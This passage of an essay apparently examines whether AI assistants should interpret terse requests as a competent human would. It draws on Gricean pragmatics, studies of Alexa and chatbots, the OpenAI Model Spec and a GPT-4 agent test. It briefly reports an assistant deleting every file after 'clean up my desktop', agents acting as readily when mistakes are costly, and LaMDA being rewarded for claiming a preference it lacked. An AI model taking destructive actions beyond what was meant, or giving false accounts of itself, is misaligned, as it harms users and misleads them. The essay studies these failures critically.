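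*Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (Panfili, Duman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early study of 23 people who already used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, at home. In 2019, the participants made requests to Alexa in an Amazon laboratory, rated its replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and explained many of their ratings to a researcher. The researchers then searched 2,279 exchanges for replies that might break one of Grice's maxims.

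| Maxim | Possible violations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (relevance) | 471 | 2.86 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

Irrelevant replies were the most common problem and got the lowest ratings. One user asked what language people speak in Monte Carlo, and Alexa answered for a place in Portugal with "Monte" in its name. Another asked what they had named their thermostat, and Alexa told them the temperature.

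Users were more forgiving about other maxims than the researchers expected. One gave full marks to a reply that recited a whole Wikipedia paragraph on astronomy. Another gave full marks to the claim that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive away. Panfili and colleagues suggest that users saw Alexa as a way to get information from the internet, and so welcomed detail and trusted what they heard.

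The complaints about relevance fit the first step of the argument, as does Hota and Jokinen's finding that users prefer replies that address what they hinted at. But people would also complain if a search engine returned results for the wrong town. The study also had no human assistant answer the same requests, so it can't show whether users judged Alexa as they would judge a person.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots built on language models. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored every message on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The scores for informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion differed by less than 1%, which could easily be chance.

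If these scores are right, people are blunter with chatbots but leave about as much for the reader to fill in. That would support the human standard, which is mainly about filling gaps. The informativeness score may be too crude to settle the matter, though, because a scorer who sees only "Clean up the contact list" can't tell whether it relies on a discussion the reader missed. The two groups of customers may also have had different problems. Zhang and Yu mention an earlier study of a chat service run by people and software together, in which users wrote longer messages and more complex sentences when they knew a person was involved.

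A blunt request can mislead a model that applies human norms too simply. If Ana wrote "list still a mess, fix by fri" to Ben, he might reasonably think she was annoyed with him, but if she types the same words to a model, she is probably just saving time. So the model should read her message as a person would if they knew she was writing to a machine.

Messages between people are also an imperfect guide to how people write to chatbots. Zhang and Yu trained a small model to recognise what customers wanted from 13,000 messages to human agents, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Accuracy rose by 2.9% in relative terms when they added blunter and more formal versions of the training messages. It fell by 1.9% when they instead rewrote the chatbot messages to look more like messages to people, perhaps because the rewriting removed clues to what the customer wanted.

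Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, seems at first to contradict the finding that people write differently to machines. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, and Blevins measured whether they do this with ChatGPT. For any class of words, such as negations, the score is:

P(a reply contains such a word, given that the message before it did) − P(a reply contains such a word)

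If users include a negation in 20% of their replies overall but in 28% of their replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.08. The table gives average scores for conversations in English. "Function words" are small grammatical words such as articles and prepositions.

| Who is replying | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
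| People asking others for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 |
| ChatGPT, to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |

Users matched ChatGPT's words about as much as people matched each other's. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so users may behave differently with current models.

This is compatible with Zhang and Yu's result, because the score subtracts how often people use such words anyway, so a general difference in style largely cancels out. Someone who never says "please" to a chatbot can still start writing "records" after the chatbot does. Blevins also describes this kind of matching as largely unconscious, so it isn't good evidence of what users expect a model to understand. People can want relevant answers while leaving out courtesies and copying their partner's words without noticing.

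In the last row of the table, ChatGPT repeated users' nouns about three times as much as they repeated its nouns. An assistant with this habit might tell Ana it has "cleaned up the contact list", which would tell her no more than Ben's "Will do".

Averages also hide large differences between users. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant, played by a hidden person. The paper describes sixteen users as hyper-efficient; they often typed just "next". Another six asked many questions but were only moderately polite, and seven were regularly polite and appreciative. One thanked, praised and even apologised to the assistant. A reader who assumed all 30 were talking as they would to a friend would misjudge about half of them.

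The word "expect" is also ambiguous. People may demand that a model read their requests sensibly while predicting that it won't. One of Panfili's participants said after a poor answer, "I should've been more specific with my question. That's on me." People who have learned to be more specific may still want a model to read their requests as a person would, but no longer count on it. None of these studies asked users what they thought the reader would fill in. Researchers could test this by having office workers write the same request to a colleague and to an AI assistant, then comparing what they left out of each.

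### What the speaker wanted and what she could expect

Under the second step, a reading can be good even if it isn't what the speaker wanted. Suppose Ana and Ben discuss the double mailing on Monday, but by Wednesday Ana is thinking about people who have stopped responding. She writes "Clean up the contact list before Friday's mailing", hoping Ben will remove those people, and he removes the duplicates. Ana doesn't get what she wanted, but she couldn't reasonably have expected Ben to do anything else.

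Conversely, an assistant that knows nothing about the last mailing might pick D at random and be right, although Ana had no reason to expect that.

On Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only if she thinks the hearer can work it out, so what she means is closely tied to what she can expect the hearer to understand. If Ana knows that Ben can't tell she has X in mind, she may want X, but she doesn't mean it by "clean up". Problems arise mostly when she is wrong about what her reader can work out.

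An objector might say that this is a fair way to treat Ben but too lenient on an assistant, whose whole purpose is to give Ana what she wants. Suppose the assistant can search her mailbox and finds a message she sent Tom that morning, saying that she is finally going to drop the inactive contacts. Because Ana didn't expect the assistant to look there, a strict interpretation of the second step makes the message irrelevant to how it should read her request. That can't be right, because the message is the best evidence available of what she wants.

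But it would also be rash to delete several hundred supporters because of an email to someone else. The assistant could ask, "You told Tom you wanted to drop the inactive contacts. Do you want me to do that here?" Evidence that a speaker didn't expect her reader to use can justify asking a question even when it doesn't justify acting.

What Ana can reasonably expect also depends on what the company behind the assistant has told her. If the screen displays "I can see this file and nothing else", she has less reason to expect D. Such a notice is useful to her, but a company could also announce that its assistant takes every request literally, and then blame users for whatever happens. The second step therefore needs a limit, perhaps that a warning counts only if ordinary users notice it and can easily act on it.

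### Which human?

The conclusion refers to "a competent human addressee", but competent people would do different things with Ana's message, so the reading depends largely on which person is chosen. Ben, as a colleague, would remove the duplicates. The temporary worker, as a stranger, might ask. A professional database manager would probably save a copy, merge repeated entries to keep any phone number that appears in only one of them, and refuse to delete anyone without written approval. A professional fundraiser might see people who have stopped responding as exactly the ones to write to, which would rule out X.

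OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* makes one such choice by comparing the company's models to "a high-integrity human assistant". The models are supposed to try to understand the user's goals and to clarify assumptions and uncertain details. This role is sensible for software that edits other people's files, but it differs from a colleague's. Ben can say that the list isn't his job or argue that the mailing is a bad idea, and Ana takes this into account when she writes to him.

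Cultures also vary in how directly people make requests and how much they expect speakers to spell out. Even speakers of one language differ. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research showing that British speakers use "please" routinely, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. British students emailing their lecturers tend to show deference, whereas Australian students write to them as equals. A reader used to British offices might therefore read an American's ordinary request as impatient.

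Elsweiler and colleagues also tested whether a user's style affects a model's replies. They ran 18,000 simulated conversations between a model playing a cook and another playing the assistant. Cooks who asked engaged questions got replies up to 90% longer than hyper-efficient cooks did, with 38% more items of information. The researchers see this as a possible source of unfairness. The assistant could also be interpreting the requests correctly, because someone who types "next" probably wants a short answer. The simulation can't distinguish between these possibilities, since no real cooks judged whether the answers were too short.

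### Why a default reading is a policy

Ben can choose an interpretation that suits Ana, but a developer trains one model for many people. When a message arrives without context, the model interprets it using the same habits, whoever sent it.

Suppose 1,000 people in different offices send Ana's message to the same assistant, which knows nothing about any of them. Of these people, 600 want D, 300 want F and 100 want X. As before, answering a question takes 2 minutes and undoing a mistake takes 5.

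| What the assistant does | People who lose time | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always removes duplicates | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Always asks | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

The cost rule doesn't settle which of these policies is better, because their totals are the same, but they affect people differently. If the assistant always asks, everyone loses a little time. If it always removes duplicates, 600 people lose nothing and 400 have to repair their lists. Those 400 may well be the same people each month, since an office that wants its formatting fixed in March probably wants the same in April. A developer can't work out which policy is fairer from facts about how people read requests. If the people who want F mostly work in smaller charities, or mostly speak another variety of English, the decision also favours one group over another.

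Human readers have habits too, but these vary from person to person, and Ben can learn Ana's preferences after one complaint. An assistant that saves a note of each correction could do the same. It would still need a default for the first message and for users who never correct it.

The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives an example very close to Ana's. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI treats this as pursuing the wrong goal because of a misunderstanding. To prevent it, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

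Under this rule, the assistant considers the action rather than the wording, which suits Ana's case. Removing an exact copy of a row is harmless on almost any assumption about what she wants, but few assumptions make it harmless to delete people from the data. The rule would also correct a fault in the agents that Ji and colleagues tested, which acted about as often when a mistake could do more damage as when it could do less. But "as appropriate" doesn't specify how likely or how serious a mistake has to be before the assistant should ask, so whoever trains the model still has to decide.

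OpenAI describes most of its guidelines as defaults that developers and users can override within limits the company sets. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for letting models follow such instructions. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people. A milder version of this worry applies to interpretation. A model that is too sure of what Ana meant can replace her instruction with the developer's idea of what a sensible user would want. She can override a default only if she knows it exists, and if her list comes back with the wrong changes, she may just think the assistant made a mistake.

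### A reader in a different position

Going from the second step to the conclusion assumes that a model should read requests as a person would, even though models and people are in different positions. The human standard can allow for an assistant that has no history with Ana, since the temporary worker has none either. It also doesn't require a model to copy people's errors, because the standard is how a competent reader would understand the request.

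It is harder to allow for how little effort checking takes a model. In relevance theory, Ben stops at the first reading that satisfies him because considering others takes effort. An assistant could try all three readings on a copy of the file in seconds, count the rows each would change, and look up whether the last mailing went to repeated addresses. Ana wouldn't expect Ben to do all this for a routine request. So an assistant that checks only as much as Ben would may be careless.

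A defender of the human standard can reply that a competent person with such fast tools would also check more. That seems right, but Ana would want only so much checking. If the assistant sends her three versions of the list, comparing them takes her longer than answering a question would. To check, it may also have to search messages she would prefer it to leave alone.

The other big difference is that a model repeats its habits. If Ben wrongly assumes that cleaning up a list includes deleting people who have stopped responding, one charity loses some supporters. A model with the same habit could do this in thousands of offices in the same week. Under the cost rule, this repetition is no reason for the model to ask more often than Ben, because the harm from mistakes and the burden of questions grow together as the number of offices rises.

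People misread requests in different ways, so a colleague who checks someone's work has a fair chance of noticing a misreading, but a second copy of the same model may misread a request in the same way as the first. However, a developer can find a recurring misreading in the records of many conversations and correct it for everyone, which nobody can do for human readers. That gives developers a reason to look for mistakes that are too rare for any single office to recognise as a pattern.

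The more of these differences a defender builds into "a competent person in its place", the less that person resembles any real person. Nobody can observe how a human reader would behave who had no past, could search a mailbox in a second and was answering thousands of people at once. Researchers can collect real data on ordinary people instead, but those readers are in a different position from the AI.

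A workable compromise is to use human readers as a starting point for the standard. Researchers could give temporary workers Ana's message, the file and the same search tools, see what they do, and then argue openly about how far a model should depart from that. For example, they might say that a model should check more than the workers did, because checking takes it little effort, but should be no quicker to delete people.

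### Proposals for different norms

Some researchers keep Grice's maxims and add to them. Panfili and colleagues propose a maxim of Priority, under which people take conversational priority over AI. Their participants freely talked over Alexa but disliked it when Alexa interrupted them. When one began, "Alexa, set a timer for", Alexa broke in with "Timer for how long?", which the user called "so annoying". Some participants also disliked unrequested tips. The evidence is thin, because the annoyed user still gave the interruption 4 out of 5, and someone who complained about a tip after a weather forecast gave that reply full marks. Panfili and colleagues present the maxim as a hypothesis that needs more research.

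Alexa's question about the timer was a good clarification question, except that the user was about to answer it. Priority therefore seems sound as a rule about timing. An assistant should let Ana finish, and should collect its questions and ask them when she isn't in the middle of something. But Priority would be too strict if it meant that only people may raise a new subject. If forty addresses had no postcode, Ben would mention it without being asked, and Ana would want an assistant to do so too.

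Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, restate Grice's four categories as requirements on replies and add two more. Benevolence forbids rude, insensitive or harmful replies, and going along with harmful requests. Transparency requires a speaker to be open about what it doesn't know, can't do and won't discuss. Miehling and colleagues accept that conversations between people and models are asymmetric, unlike those Grice had in mind. They still want to hold both sides to the same maxims, though each may comply differently, because this makes each side more predictable to the other.

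Transparency would help with the missing history. The assistant might say, "I can see the list but not your earlier mailings, so I don't know what went wrong last time." Ben never needs to say this, because Ana knows roughly what he remembers. Grice's maxim of quantity could arguably require the same sentence, since Ana needs this information and doesn't have it. If so, Transparency is mostly an existing norm applied to a speaker whose limits are hard to see.

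Miehling and colleagues also give an example that counts against copying people too closely. When Google was training LaMDA, an earlier model, raters often marked it down for replying "I don't know" when asked for its favourite island. That answer would be slightly dull from a person, but it was accurate for LaMDA. By applying an ordinary human expectation, the raters rewarded the model for claiming a preference it didn't have.

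Neither added maxim helps to choose among F, D and X, since both are mostly about how a model should reply. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) comes closer to the problem of interpretation by letting norms vary with the kind of conversation. They think Grice's maxims can guide cooperative exchanges with a model, but they add separate ideals for domains such as scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative work. A scientist usually wants claims backed by evidence, while a novelist may want a model to make things up.

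This suggests that an assistant should imitate someone who is competent in the relevant domain, but Ana's message belongs to at least two domains. A fundraiser may want to keep people who have stopped responding, while someone responsible for data protection may want to delete old records. An assistant would have to decide which domain the message belongs to, and that is nearly the same as deciding what she means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also limit their account to English and leave open whether other languages and traditions would lead to different ideals.

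In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) doubts that theories about people suit language models at all. Gricean theories assume rational participants who cooperate and care about truth, while a model produces probable sequences of words. He thinks probabilistic accounts fit better, especially the rational speech act model, because they treat communication as optimising under uncertainty.

But how a system works doesn't settle what people should require of it. A calculator and a child do sums in different ways, but the same answer is right for both. The rational speech act model is also a theory of human cooperation, and Gvoždiak notes that it draws on Grice. He also goes too far in holding that a user and a model can never, even in principle, arrive at the same background assumptions. They may never share all of them, but for Friday's mailing Ana would only need to add that people got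 two letters last time.

Gvoždiak is more persuasive about users. He complains that researchers measure models against people but pay little attention to how people change when they write to a model. Prompt-writing guides, for example, advise users to give the model a role and describe the situation in detail. He uses "context frustration" for what people feel when they keep adding background and the model's answers still miss the point.

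This complicates the first step of the argument. If assistants often miss the point, Ana will learn to spell everything out. A more literal reading would then suit her messages better, because she would leave nothing to infer. A developer could cite those messages as evidence that users don't want assistants to read as a person would, even though users learned to write that way because assistants read them poorly. So users' current habits can't be the only evidence for a standard. It also matters how much work those habits take, and whether users would go back to shorter messages if they could rely on the assistant to understand them.

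### An agent with Gricean norms and one without

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, tested whether Grice's maxims improve how an agent handles instructions. They used the gem puzzles on which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS. Two versions of an agent based on GPT-4 each received 55 instructions. Both versions had a description of the puzzle, general advice on interpretation and 14 worked examples. One version also had norms based on the maxims, which it used to check the instruction before replying:

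| Fault in the instruction | Norm it breaks | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a detail | Quantity | Work out the detail and act |
| It asks for something that doesn't exist | Quality | Ask, and offer alternatives |
| It has nothing to do with the task | Relation | Ask, and offer alternatives |
| It fits several actions | Manner | Ask, and offer alternatives |

In one puzzle, the person asks, "Can you pass me the red keys?" There are three red keys, and two red doors stand between the person and a gem. The agent with norms detected that the person hadn't specified how many keys to bring, inferred that it should be two, and fetched the nearest two, while the agent without norms brought one.

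| | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions (%) | 95.3 | 74.7 |
| Correct options when asking (%) | 97.7 | 90.7 |
| Relevance of replies (%) | 96.4 | 76.4 |
| Clarity of replies (%) | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Average length of replies (characters) | 228 | 401 |

The difference in correct options could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. The agent with norms identified the fault, or the absence of one, in 52 of the 55 instructions. Its three mistakes were to treat clear instructions as incomplete.

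These results show that the added instructions helped GPT-4 with these puzzles. They are weaker evidence that Grice's maxims in particular made the difference. The agent with norms had to name what was wrong with each instruction and explain its reasoning before it replied, and it had worked examples to follow. Any other sensible checklist might have had a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test one. The first author also did all the scoring, including the judgments of relevance and clarity. GPT-4 is an old model and was poor at working out routes and positions, so some of its errors had little to do with interpreting what people meant.

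Only 5 of the instructions required the agent to supply a missing detail, which is the main skill Ana's message calls for. Grice's hearers also treat an apparent lapse from a maxim as a hint, whereas the agent first classified it as a fault. It then asked the person for a better instruction, unless the fault was a missing detail.

Having the agent infer missing details but ask about ambiguous requests works when the two faults are easy to tell apart, but Ana's message has both. It leaves out a detail, so the agent should work out what she wants and act, but it also fits several actions, so the agent should ask. Whether the agent edits her list would depend on which description it happened to choose, and neither description reflects how badly a mistake would affect her.
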